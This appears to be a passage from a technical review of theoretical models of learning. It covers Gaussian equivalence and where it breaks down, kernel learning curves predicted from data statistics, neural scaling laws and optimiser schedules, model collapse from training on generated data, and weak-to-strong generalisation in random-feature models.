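They used generalised cross-validation, which needs only the training data, to predict the squared test error. Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The table gives the correlation of three estimates with the measured error across different amounts of data and ridge penalties. The middle column's estimate uses only the eigenvalues of the features and two fitted constants, and the right column's uses the length of the student's weight vector, as many worst-case bounds do.

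| Images and network | Generalised cross-validation | Eigenvalues only | Length of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

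The estimate based on the weights had the wrong sign on every data set. Wei and colleagues proved that cross-validation is accurate whenever the measured and true covariance matrices are related through the effective ridge as the theory for Gaussian features predicts. Their experiment is strong evidence for this relation in real networks, but it is less direct evidence for Gaussian equivalence because it did not compare the images with a Gaussian substitute.

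The same theory explained why pretraining helps. The variances of pretrained features fell off more slowly across directions than those of random features, which by itself makes learning harder. Pretrained features were still better because the labels depended more heavily on the high-variance directions.

### Learning curves from pixel statistics

These tests started with measured features. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that the pixels themselves are Gaussian. Under that assumption, one can calculate the covariance of the features from that of the pixels without constructing the kernel matrix.

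The method starts with the main directions of variation in the images and their variances γᵢ. Let zᵢ be an image's coordinate along direction i, rescaled to variance one. Karkada and colleagues proposed that the eigenfunctions of the kernel are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates, such as z₁, z₁z₂ or (z₁² − 1)/√2. For a wide Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²), each additional factor of zᵢ multiplies the eigenvalue by γᵢ/σ². They proved this for Gaussian data in the limit of a very wide kernel.

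Suppose σ = 2, and z₁ and z₂ have variances 0.2 and 0.1. Relative to the constant function, z₁ has an eigenvalue of 0.05, z₂ has 0.025, and z₁z₂ has 0.00125. A linear function of a coordinate with variance 0.005 also has a relative eigenvalue of 0.00125. Kernel regression therefore needs about as much data to learn this linear function as to learn z₁z₂.

The researchers still had to express the real labels in terms of these polynomials, using 80,000 images and 30,000 polynomials. Because the pixels are not quite Gaussian, the polynomials overlap slightly, and measuring each coefficient separately counted some of the signal twice. The researchers removed the overlap from each polynomial in turn, starting with the lowest degree, then entered the coefficients and eigenvalues into the effective-ridge formula for the test error.

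The predictions agreed well with measured learning curves on three image collections: CIFAR-5m (five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers, and a reduced version of ImageNet. The tasks included separating vehicles from animals and odd digits from even ones. Predictions that assumed equal variance in every direction were poor, so accurate predictions required the pixels' covariance.

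Karkada and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the method fails. If the kernel is too narrow, high-degree terms are no longer small and the predicted eigenvalues are wrong. For other kernels, the predictions hold only if the images have nearly equal length, which happens when many directions contribute to the variance. They measured this with the effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ². Predictions for the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/σ), required a value of about 20, but unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have only about 9. For this kernel and the neural tangent kernel, they made the variances more equal and rescaled each image to the same length, so those predictions apply to preprocessed images.

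The third condition is that the data be "Gaussian enough", which Karkada and colleagues did not define precisely. Their method worked best on CIFAR-10, less well on house numbers, worse on MNIST and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics. The main coordinates of the simpler data sets were visibly less Gaussian. Loureiro and colleagues nevertheless succeeded on MNIST because they measured the covariance of the features, whereas Karkada and colleagues had to infer it from the pixels. A data set can therefore suit a formula that starts from features but not one that starts from pixels.

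### When the loss is not squared

The formula of Loureiro and colleagues predicted the squared error on Fashion-MNIST but not the share of misclassified images. It also failed for logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of animals and other objects. The student's outputs on real images were distributed differently than predicted, especially in the tails. The formula was accurate on similar images from a generative adversarial network, which turns Gaussian noise into realistic pictures.

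Gaussian inputs can give the right squared error but the wrong classification error. Suppose a classifier's average output for one class is 1, and it makes a mistake whenever the output is negative. Within the class, a two-valued property of the images adds or subtracts 0.5, and the outputs also have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outputs cluster around 0.5 and 1.5, and about 0.3% are negative. Replacing the two-valued property with a Gaussian one of the same variance raises this to about 3.2%, but the mean squared distance from the label 1 stays at 0.29.

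Mai and Liao studied this type of data, a mixture of classes whose members vary through non-Gaussian factors. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) list it among the known cases where trained weights align with a special structure in the data. The balance condition and similar assumptions exclude such alignment, but a classifier may benefit from it.

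Yaakoubi and colleagues also give a general description of the breakdown. Let μ be the average of the trained weights over many possible training sets. For a new input x, the student's output is approximately

x·μ + αz,

where z is independent Gaussian noise and α measures how much the weights vary from one training set to another. The second term is always Gaussian. The output as a whole is therefore Gaussian exactly when x·μ is. If μ is spread over many weakly dependent inputs, the central limit theorem applies. If it points along a two-valued factor, the output keeps the two clusters. This description rests on two unproved assumptions: that a comparison theorem for Gaussian data extends to other data, and that the trained weights themselves vary in a Gaussian way.

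In a simulation with 50 examples and 30 independent inputs, each with a two-peaked distribution, the training loss was gradually changed from squared error to absolute error. With squared error, Gaussian inputs gave the correct test error, although the student's outputs were visibly non-Gaussian. As soon as the loss included some absolute error, the Gaussian prediction no longer matched the test error.

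### When there is enough data to learn the remainder

Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the inputs Gaussian and the features random, but let the numbers of examples and features both grow like d². The student then has enough data to learn quadratic functions, so it can use the part of the activation that Gaussian equivalence treats as noise.

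They compared two teachers with 50 inputs and 1,250 examples, using ReLU features. One teacher combined all the quadratic and cubic terms with random coefficients. The other used quadratic and cubic polynomials of a single weighted sum of the inputs. Gaussian equivalence gives the same predictions for both teachers. Those predictions were right for the first teacher with every loss tested. For the second, they were right only when the student was both trained on the squared error and scored by it. The predictions were wrong if the student was trained on the hinge loss, which penalises examples on or near the wrong side of the boundary, or if it was scored by the number of misclassified examples.

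The reason is that the first teacher's output is a sum of many small terms and so is nearly Gaussian. The second teacher's quadratic part is (u² − 1)/√2, where u is its single weighted sum. This part has mean zero and variance one but never falls below −0.71, while a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance falls below that value 24% of the time. The quadratic part is also positive only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for the Gaussian. The output of a student that learns this part is skewed in the same way. When n is proportional to d, the student cannot learn it, which is why the theorem of Hu and Lu holds in that case.

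Wen and colleagues corrected the theory with a model that keeps a Gaussian substitute for almost all the features and adds a few non-Gaussian ones that depend on the teacher's special directions. The model is still simple enough to solve, and they proved that it gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of teachers and losses. To use it, the theorist must know which directions are special, and for real labels these are usually unknown.

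### What networks learn after the covariance

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt reported in 2023 that networks trained by gradient descent first classify inputs by their means and covariances, which a Gaussian captures, and only later use statistics that a Gaussian does not capture. A Gaussian substitute for real data can therefore describe early training well but become misleading later.

Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks whose hidden representations were free to adapt, each on a single Hermite polynomial of either Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images. The training time needed to reach a squared error of 0.1 was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the kernel eigenvalue predicted from the data covariance. The covariance therefore predicted the order in which the networks learned these functions, even outside the lazy regime. But the researchers chose the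 polynomials themselves, and real labels may depend on features with no such simple form.

Goldt and colleagues observed a related progression in the functions that networks learn, rather than in the input statistics. When trained to separate odd MNIST digits from even ones, two-layer networks of different sizes first reached about the same error as a network with a single hidden unit. After a plateau, the larger ones improved further. The same happened on hidden manifold data, where, according to the equations, the delay occurs because hidden units need time to take on different roles.

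In hierarchical data, small features combine into larger ones, and much of the useful information may lie in combinations that a covariance matrix does not capture. A network that learns only the mean and covariance of its inputs would miss this information.

### A working rule

The covariance of the features and their average products with the labels are usually enough to predict the squared error of ridge regression on fixed features. Measuring this covariance directly is safer than deriving it from pixels, which also requires a suitable kernel and nearly Gaussian inputs. The prediction becomes less reliable when the training set includes most of the images used to estimate the covariance.

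For any other loss, a simple check is to plot a histogram of the student's outputs on fresh inputs. If it has two peaks, a sharp edge or unexpectedly heavy tails, a Gaussian formula will probably give the wrong error, and the model has to include the directions responsible explicitly. A smooth bell curve is encouraging but does not prove equivalence, because the labels can still depend on the outputs in a non-Gaussian way. If the hidden layers are still learning, the check needs repeating as training continues.

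## Power-law data and neural scaling laws

The errors of ridge regression depend on how the variance of the features is spread across directions. If the variances follow a power law, the learning curve does too, and it resembles the curves that engineers measure on language models.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In 2020 Kaplan and co-workers found that its test loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of computation, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. Such relations are called neural scaling laws. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, describe how a bottleneck stops this decline. If the number of parameters is fixed and the data grow, the loss falls along a power law and then levels off at a plateau whose height depends on the number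 of parameters. Likewise, if the amount of data is fixed and the number of parameters grows, the loss falls along a power law and then levels off at a height that depends on the amount of data.

Engineers use these laws to plan large training runs from small ones. One pass through the data takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less data. Kaplan's fits favoured increasing parameters faster than tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and co-workers found that both should grow at the same rate, a result known as the Chinchilla rule after their model. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the disagreement by either including or excluding the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers.

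### A power law in the data

Maloney and colleagues measured the variances along the principal directions of CIFAR-10 images and of Wikipedia text converted to vectors with GPT-2's embedding. From about the tenth direction onwards, the i-th largest variance was roughly proportional to i^−(1+s), where s is the spectral exponent. The variances showed no gap separating a few important directions from noise.

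Raw inputs have a limited number of directions, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Linear mixtures of the pixels cannot add any, but Maloney and colleagues found that random ReLU features continue the power law beyond this limit. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved that a random layer with a polynomial activation function keeps the exponent of Gaussian inputs, apart from logarithmic factors. They measured an exponent of 1.35 for the variances of CIFAR-10, so s was 0.35. In the last layer of three trained networks, the exponent was between 1.40 and 1.53.

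### Why the loss follows a power law

In the power-law random-feature model, each example has M hidden coordinates, where M is much larger than n or p. The coordinates are independent Gaussians, and the i-th has variance λᵢ = i^−(1+s). The teacher's label is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, with random weights of the same typical size. The student receives p random linear mixtures of the coordinates and fits the labels by ridge regression. The hidden coordinates stand for the many nonlinear features that a network could compute from an image or text.

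Suppose the student learns the first k directions perfectly and nothing about the others. Its error is the variance that the remaining directions contribute to the label:

Σ λᵢ over i > k ≈ k^(−s)/s.

The student can determine at most about n directions from n examples and represent at most about p directions with p features. Its error is therefore proportional to min(n, p)^(−s).

The effective-ridge formula confirms this and gives the constant. With unlimited features, no label noise and no explicit ridge, the formula gives an error of nκ. The effective ridge κ is close to the variance of the n-th direction, so κ is proportional to n^−(1+s) and the error is proportional to n^(−s).

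For s = 0.3, which is close to the value for CIFAR-10, the error is about 5.4n^(−0.3), roughly 60% more than if the student learned exactly the first n directions. As a share of the label's variance, the error is 17% with 1,000 examples, 8.6% with 10,000 and 4.3% with 100,000. Ten times the data halves the error, and reducing it to a tenth takes more than 2,000 times the data.

When p and n are both finite and the labels are noiseless, Maloney and colleagues' exact formula stays the same if p and n are swapped. Without a ridge, it has the usual peak at p = n. With the best ridge, their simulations closely followed the simpler expression

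L ∝ (1/p + 1/n)^s.

This expression includes the plateau. For s = 0.3 and 10,000 features, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the loss by 16%, and unlimited data would lower it by only 19%. If computation scales as p × n, the best choice is p = n, as in the Chinchilla rule, and halving the loss takes 100 times as much computation.

The power law ends when n or p approaches M, because the student runs out of new directions to learn. Maloney and colleagues suggested estimating M for natural language by looking for where the power law ends in larger models.

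*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the fall of the loss from its approach to a plateau. In the example with 10,000 features, the loss is 2.9% above its plateau with 100,000 examples and 0.3% above it with a million. This gap falls as 1/n for any s. The paper predicts the same exponent of 1 for any model whose predictions approach a smooth limit, and confirms it in deep networks on standard image datasets, where network width takes the place of p.

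The exponent of the main fall depends on the data. Bahri and colleagues found that it stayed the same when they merged image classes into broader ones but changed a lot when they switched data sets or added noise to the images. The model implies this pattern if the spectrum of the inputs sets the exponent.

### Training time

These results assume that the student trains until its weights stop changing. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds training time as a variable. Because the student reuses its examples, the order parameters become functions of two times. They measure how similar the errors are at two moments and how strongly a small disturbance at one moment affects the student later.

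The long-time result has a simple explanation. Gradient descent learns a direction at a rate proportional to its variance, so direction i takes about i^(1+s) steps. After t steps, the student has learned about t^(1/(1+s)) directions, and the loss is proportional to

t^(−s/(1+s)).

For s = 0.3, the exponent is 0.23 for training steps and 0.30 for data and parameters. Halving the loss therefore takes ten times the data or parameters, but 20 times the training steps.

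Training time must therefore grow faster than model size. The errors from limited model size p and limited training time t balance when t is proportional to p^(1+s). If the computation C is p × t, the best p grows as C^0.43 and the best t as C^0.57. With 100 times the computation, the model should have 7.4 times as many parameters and train for 13.5 times as many steps, which reduces the loss to 55% of its earlier value.

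Bordelon and colleagues also showed that the gap between training and test loss builds up gradually when the student reuses its data. Averaging several small models lowers the loss less than using the same computation for one larger model. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) solved a related model with noisy training. The test error in this model falls to a minimum and then rises, and they calculated when to stop training.

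### Phases of compute-optimal training

The best balance between parameters and steps also depends on the task. Let direction i contribute to the variance of the label in proportion to i^(−a), and let b = 1 + s. With equal teacher weights, a = b. A larger a makes the task easier because the first few directions account for more of that variance.

Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of new examples at each step, adds two further errors. The random choice of examples makes the weights fluctuate, which contributes about t^−(2−1/b). The random features also mix strong directions with weak ones, and this distortion contributes about t^−(1−1/b)/p. Kramp and colleagues credit Paquette, Paquette, Xiao and Pennington with identifying several phases in this model in 2024. The best allocation in each phase follows from setting its two largest errors equal. For s above zero there are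 three:

| Phase | Task | Errors that balance | Parameters grow as | Steps grow as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a < b + 1 | Too few steps; too few parameters | C^(1/(1+b)) | C^(b/(1+b)) |
| II | b + 1 < a < 2b | Too few steps; distortion | C^((a−b)/a) | C^(b/a) |
| III | a > 2b | Fluctuations; distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(1/2) |

With a fixed batch size and no repeated data, the number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps. Phase III therefore gives the Chinchilla rule exactly, whatever the values of a and b. Two more phases also give it, because their variances fall more slowly than 1/i and the step size must therefore shrink as the model grows. The phase I example with s = 0.3 comes fairly close, with exponents of 0.43 and 0.57. One therefore cannot infer the phase from a measured exponent near one half.

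### Learning rates and optimisers

The learning rate is the size of each training step. A high rate learns weak directions sooner but makes the weights fluctuate more. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) calculated the best schedule for changing the rate during a run of known length T. With the best constant rate, the loss falls towards its noise floor with exponent (a−1)/(a−1+b). With the best schedule, the exponent rises to (a−1) divided by the larger of a and b. For a = 3.5 and b = 5, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and exponents fitted to numerical solutions agreed with both values.

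The best learning-rate schedule also depends on a and b. If a > b, which Bordelon and Mori call the easy case, the learning rate should decline throughout training and start lower for longer runs. If a < b, the hard case, it should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run and then drop quickly. This second schedule resembles warmup-stable-decay, which engineers already use, but without the warmup. The hard case is unrelated to the hard phase of the perceptron. In their experiments, image classifiers behaved like the hard case, since the best base rate did not depend on the length of the run, while small language models behaved like the easy case.

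The model has also inspired a new optimiser. Standard optimisers use momentum, an average of recent gradients over a fixed number of steps. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, argued that on power-law data the averaging period should grow with training time. Lengthening the period alone makes training unstable, so their optimiser, ADANA, also reduces the weight of the average on a schedule derived from the power-law model. In tests on language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, AdamW, a widely used optimiser, needed up to 1.4 times as much computation as ADANA to reach the same loss. With a suitable setting, ADANA's advantage grew with model size. In simple settings, theory relates the best reduction schedule to the data's spectrum, but for language models they tuned it by experiment.

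The choice of optimiser might also change the exponent for model size. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) compares gradient descent with natural gradient, which rescales the directions so that it learns all of them at the same rate. In random-feature regression with s = 1, the fitted exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for natural gradient.

Much of this difference may come from unfinished training. Gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps, while natural gradient solved for the final weights directly. At the step size used, 2,000 steps are enough to learn only about 50 directions when s = 1 and about 15 when s = 2. The fits used students with 200 to 5,000 features, so most of the extra features could hardly help gradient descent. Its exponent was almost zero at s = 2, as expected if training time was the limit. Ramani and Jain also cite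 evidence that the advantage of Muon, an optimiser that similarly equalises directions, shrinks from 1.4-fold in small language models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. As a direct test, they propose training language models on data with a flatter spectrum to see whether the advantage disappears.

### Rare features and rare words

In the Gaussian model, every coordinate is active in every example. Real features may instead be rare, like a technical term that appears in one document in a million. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies a model in which coordinate i is usually zero and is active with a probability that falls as a power of i.

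Suppose all coordinates have the same size when active, and coordinate i is active with probability i^−(1+s). The variances are the same as before, so the exponent for parameters is still s. But a student cannot learn a coordinate that never appears in its training set, and coordinate i first appears after about i^(1+s) examples. With n examples, the student has seen about n^(1/(1+s)) coordinates, and its loss falls with exponent s/(1+s). For s = 0.3, ten times the parameters halves the loss, while ten times the data lowers it by 41%. As computation grows, it is therefore best to increase data faster than parameters. Sous and Winer also observed unequal exponents in a nonlinear two-layer network.

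Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, applied similar mathematics to words. Their student predicts the next word from the current one alone. It represents each word in the vocabulary by N random numbers, where N is smaller than the vocabulary, and learns only how to turn these numbers into a prediction. The i-th most common word has a frequency pᵢ proportional to i^(−z), a relation known as Zipf's law. With plenty of data, the extra error caused by the limited width is proportional to Nν, where ν solves

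N = Σ pᵢ/(pᵢ + ν).

This is the equation for the effective ridge, with word frequencies in place of variances and width in place of the number of examples. If z is above 1, the error falls as N^−(z−1).

However, Enoch and Dohmatob measured z = 0.94 in two collections of English text. For z below 1 and a very large vocabulary, the error hardly falls until N is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary. With a realistic vocabulary, the error falls gradually, but not as a power law. It roughly follows the share of text made up of words beyond rank N. For 50,257 words and z = 0.94, this share is about 62% at N = 100, 42% at 1,000 and 18% at 10,000, so the curve bends downwards on logarithmic axes. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on the same two collections.

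### Predicted and fitted exponents

A power law's match to a measured loss curve means little if researchers chose the exponent to fit the curve. The table separates exponents fitted to losses from those derived from theory or independent measurements.

| Work | Predicted in advance | Fitted to losses |
|---|---|---|
| Maloney and colleagues | Equal exponents s for data and features, in simulations where they set s | None in the exact formula |
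| Bahri and colleagues | Exponent 1 near a plateau; for random features, the main exponent from the measured spectrum | Main exponents of deep networks |
| Bordelon and colleagues | Exponents for time, data and parameters, given a and b | Exponents of a convolutional network for time and width |
| Bordelon and Mori | Exponents for each schedule, given a and b | None needed for the comparison of best learning rates in real networks |
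| Ramani and Jain | Only that the gap between optimisers should grow with s | All exponents |
| Sous and Winer | Separate exponents for data and parameters, given the feature frequencies and sizes | None in the theory |
| Enoch and Dohmatob | The error curve, given the word frequencies | None in the theory; they measured z from word counts |

None of these works predicted the exponent of a large language model before measuring its loss. Later attempts start from the statistics of text instead of a feature spectrum.

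### Scaling laws on random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues challenged the idea that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in random walks on a graph, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. The graph had 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, and every pair of nodes had the same chance of being connected. Neither the node frequencies nor the transitions followed a power law.

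The loss followed power laws in the number of parameters and the amount of data, with average fitted exponents of 1.03 and 0.75 respectively. Power laws fitted better than exponential curves, with about one seventh of the squared error for parameters and one twenty-fourth for data.

A power law in the amount of data is not surprising even here, because a student that only counted how often each transition occurs would have an excess loss proportional to 1/n, as in Bahri and colleagues' approach to a plateau. But the transformers' loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75, and counting does not explain why the loss also follows a power law in the number of parameters. The spectral theory could still apply if the relevant spectrum is that of the transformer's internal features, which might follow a power law even when the data do not. Measuring that spectrum would test this possibility.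 The experiment shows only that power-law data are not necessary for a scaling law; they can still be sufficient.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on increasingly simple imitations of language, ending with text in which each token depends only on the previous one. As the text became simpler, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. They warn that fitting a curve without the irreducible loss, the loss a perfect model would still have, can make the exponent less than half its true size. Comparing a theoretical exponent with a published one is therefore unreliable unless both treat this loss in the same way.

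### Several mechanisms, one curve

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three explanations for the main fall in the loss. One is geometric. If the data vary in D independent ways, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^D times as many examples, so the exponent should be inversely proportional to D. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this for students trained on random teachers, but the relation was less clear for networks trained on real images. For smooth kernels, the geometric and spectral explanations agree, because the dimension of the data determines how fast the variances fall. Other researchers suppose that a model learns separate skills, starting with the most common.

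Different causes can produce the same exponent. Gradient descent on fixed features takes i^(1+s) steps to learn direction i. When features are rare, feature i takes i^(1+s) examples to appear. In both cases, direction or feature i contributes i^−(1+s) to the loss, so the loss falls with the number of steps or examples with exponent s/(1+s), or 0.23 for s = 0.3. If each training step uses new examples, both cases also give the same best division of computation between parameters and data. A fitted exponent of 0.23 could therefore result from slow optimisation or from rare features.

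Experiments can distinguish these two causes. More passes over the same data help if training was too short, but not if a feature never appeared in the data. A better optimiser should also help only in the first case.

### When the features are learned

All these solvable models keep the student's features fixed. Maloney and colleagues took the models' success as a sign that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. Feature learning may not be needed to produce a power law, but Bordelon and colleagues found that networks that learned features could have better exponents than their fixed-feature model allows. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) extends that model by training the matrix that produces the features as well as the output weights. The training equations are then nonlinear, so the random-matrix formulas for fixed features no longer apply,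 but equations for correlations and responses over time still describe the dynamics.

*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) solves a case in which learning features greatly reduces the number of examples needed. The teacher computes hidden features, each a random polynomial of degree q in the d inputs, and adds up their squares with weights that fall as a power of the feature's rank. The label has degree 2q in the inputs, and a standard kernel method needs more than about d^(2q) examples to learn it. The student instead estimates the hidden features first, which takes about d^q examples for the strongest one. With 100 inputs and q = 2, this is roughly 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

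The student learns each feature abruptly, once there are enough examples for its signal to stand out from the noise. The number of examples required is inversely proportional to the square of the feature's weight. If the squared weights fall as i^−(1+s), feature i needs about d^q × i^(1+s) examples. Many sudden improvements add up to a smooth power law, again with exponent s/(1+s).

The smooth loss curve does not show the order in which the student learns the features, so measuring how well it has recovered each one is more informative about the mechanism than measuring the total loss. In simulations, the student learned the features in the predicted order, although the thresholds were less sharp than in an infinite system. The student used a special algorithm that estimates one layer at a time, so the result does not show that ordinary gradient descent would learn the features as efficiently.

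## Learning from a model's own output or from a weaker model

In the settings so far, every training label came from the true rule, sometimes with independent noise. Engineers also train models on text, images and labels that other models produced. Labels from a model share its errors, so the errors may not average out with more examples. Theorists have used linear regression and random features to study two cases: a series of models that each learn from the output of earlier ones, and a large model that learns from a smaller one.

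### Repeated training on generated data

Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on model output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using generated data in linear regression. The first student fits n real examples, each with d independent Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance σ². It then relabels the same inputs, adding fresh noise of the same variance, much as a language model picks its words partly at random. The next student learns from these labels, produces its own, and so on. Every student uses ordinary least squares, and n is at least d + 2.

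Least squares recovers the weights exactly from noiseless labels, so only the noise causes errors. Let η_g be the error in the weights that comes from fitting the noise of generation g. The first student learns w\* + η₁, and its average excess error is

σ²d/(n − d − 1).

If the new labels replace the old ones, student g starts from the previous student's weights and adds one more error:

w_g = w_(g−1) + η_g.

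These errors are uncorrelated, so their squared sizes add up on average. After g generations, the excess error is g times the first student's.

If the labels accumulate instead, student g fits g sets of labels for the same inputs, and its weights are the average of g separate fits. The first g − 1 fits average to w_(g−1), and the newest gives w_(g−1) + η_g. The result is

w_g = w_(g−1) + η_g/g.

Generation g now adds only 1/g² times the first student's error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first student's.

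With 100 inputs and 1,101 examples, the first student's excess error is 0.1σ². The table also includes an intermediate case in which generation g discards all earlier data but produces g times as many new labels.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.10σ² |
| 10 | 1.0σ² | 0.29σ² | 0.155σ² |
| 100 | 10σ² | 0.52σ² | 0.163σ² |
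| 1,000 | 100σ² | 0.75σ² | 0.164σ² |

In the intermediate case, the error grows without limit, but only logarithmically with the number of generations. A large data set is therefore not enough to stop the growth. Accumulation stops it, but the generated labels still do harm, since the first student, trained only on real data, has the lowest error.

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe derived the result for replaced data earlier, in *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024). They also found that models can collapse without any label noise if the first student has too little data to learn the rule. For example, with half as many examples as weights, the minimum-norm student captures half of the teacher's squared length. If each generation uses fresh inputs, each later student captures half of the previous student's squared length, so the error rises from 50% of the label variance to 75% and then 88%.

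Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the same comparison on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Their "real" data were TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test loss rose over the generations when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. When new stories replaced old ones but the set grew, the loss rose more slowly, as in the middle column of the table.

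Other kinds of model followed the theory less closely. In a diffusion model that generates molecular shapes, replacing the earlier data caused most of the damage in the first generation trained on generated data, and little afterwards. In a model that generates faces, the loss rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite Martínez and co-workers, who found that a different image model with a much smaller data set deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

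### How a small share of generated data can halt progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They mixed real examples with a share p of examples labelled by a second linear rule, which differs from the true one by c² in mean squared output. With far more examples than inputs, the excess error of least squares is approximately

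σ²d/n + p²c².

Only the first term vanishes as n grows. With unlimited data, the student learns the average of the two rules, weighted by their shares of the examples. Its output is wrong by p times the difference between the rules, which gives a squared error of p²c².

If 1% of the labels are synthetic, d is 100, and c² and σ² are both 1, the excess error with 10,000 examples is 0.0103, hardly above the 0.0101 for purely real data. With 100 million examples, it is 0.0001, about 100 times the error with real data. Even 1% is enough to stop the improvement, but in this example the effect becomes noticeable only when the error is very small.

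The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about the generator. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed while n grows, so the generated labels never improve. If the generator instead learned from a real data set that grew in proportion to n, c² would fall like 1/n and the usual scaling would still hold. In the model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the generator starts from real data and its error stays bounded, but the amount of real data stays fixed from one generation to the next.

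They also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as error that stops falling as the data set grows. The accumulating student collapses only in the second sense. After 1,000 generations it has 1.1 million examples, but its error is still 0.164σ². The same number of real examples would reduce the error to about 0.0001σ².

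Giving synthetic examples less weight in the loss restores the scaling only if their weight goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also tried repeatedly retraining the generator on a mixture of its own output and real data. This recovered the original scaling rate, but in their simulations the student did worse than one trained only on the real data in the mixture.

They trained two-layer networks on MNIST digits, with some of the labels coming from another network. As they added data, performance improved more slowly and then stopped improving, both for random features and for fully trained networks. They then trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on stories, some generated by another GPT-2 model of the same size. Synthetic stories slowed the improvement, but the predicted plateau did not appear within the range they tested. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models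 did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion, as the random-feature theory suggests.

Neither theory includes selection of the generated data. In practice, engineers can discard bad stories or check whether generated code runs, which adds information the generator did not have.

### How a student can outperform its teacher

In 2023 Burns and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, a far weaker language model, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The student, GPT-4, outperformed its teacher, a result known as weak-to-strong generalisation. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, describe the student's performance as comparable to GPT-3.5's. In this setting, the teacher is a trained model that makes errors, and the true rule is called the target.

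*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can beat its teacher even without the extensive knowledge GPT-4 had before it saw these labels. The teacher is a random-feature network with few hidden units, trained on unlimited true labels, so its errors come only from its small width. The student has many more random features but learns only from the teacher's labels.

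The teacher's output is the closest function to the target that its features can form. If the target has variance one and the teacher's squared error is ε, this output is therefore the sum of two uncorrelated parts: the target multiplied by 1 − ε, and a stray part with variance ε(1 − ε). When ε = 0.10, the missing 10% of the target contributes 0.01 to the error, and the stray part contributes 0.09. A student that could drop the stray part would have an error of 0.01, a tenth of its teacher's.

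Early stopping removes most of the stray part because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. Suppose the target lies along a single direction of variance 1, and there are 10,000 other directions of variance 0.001. A teacher with about 90 random features then has an error of 0.10, and nearly all of its stray part lies in the low-variance directions. After training time t, a very wide student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the teacher's output along each direction of variance λ. At t = 7, it has learned 99.9% of the high-variance direction but only 0.7% of each low-variance one, and its error is 0.010. By t = 7,000, it has learned the stray part too, and its error is back to 0.10, even though it has unlimited training inputs.

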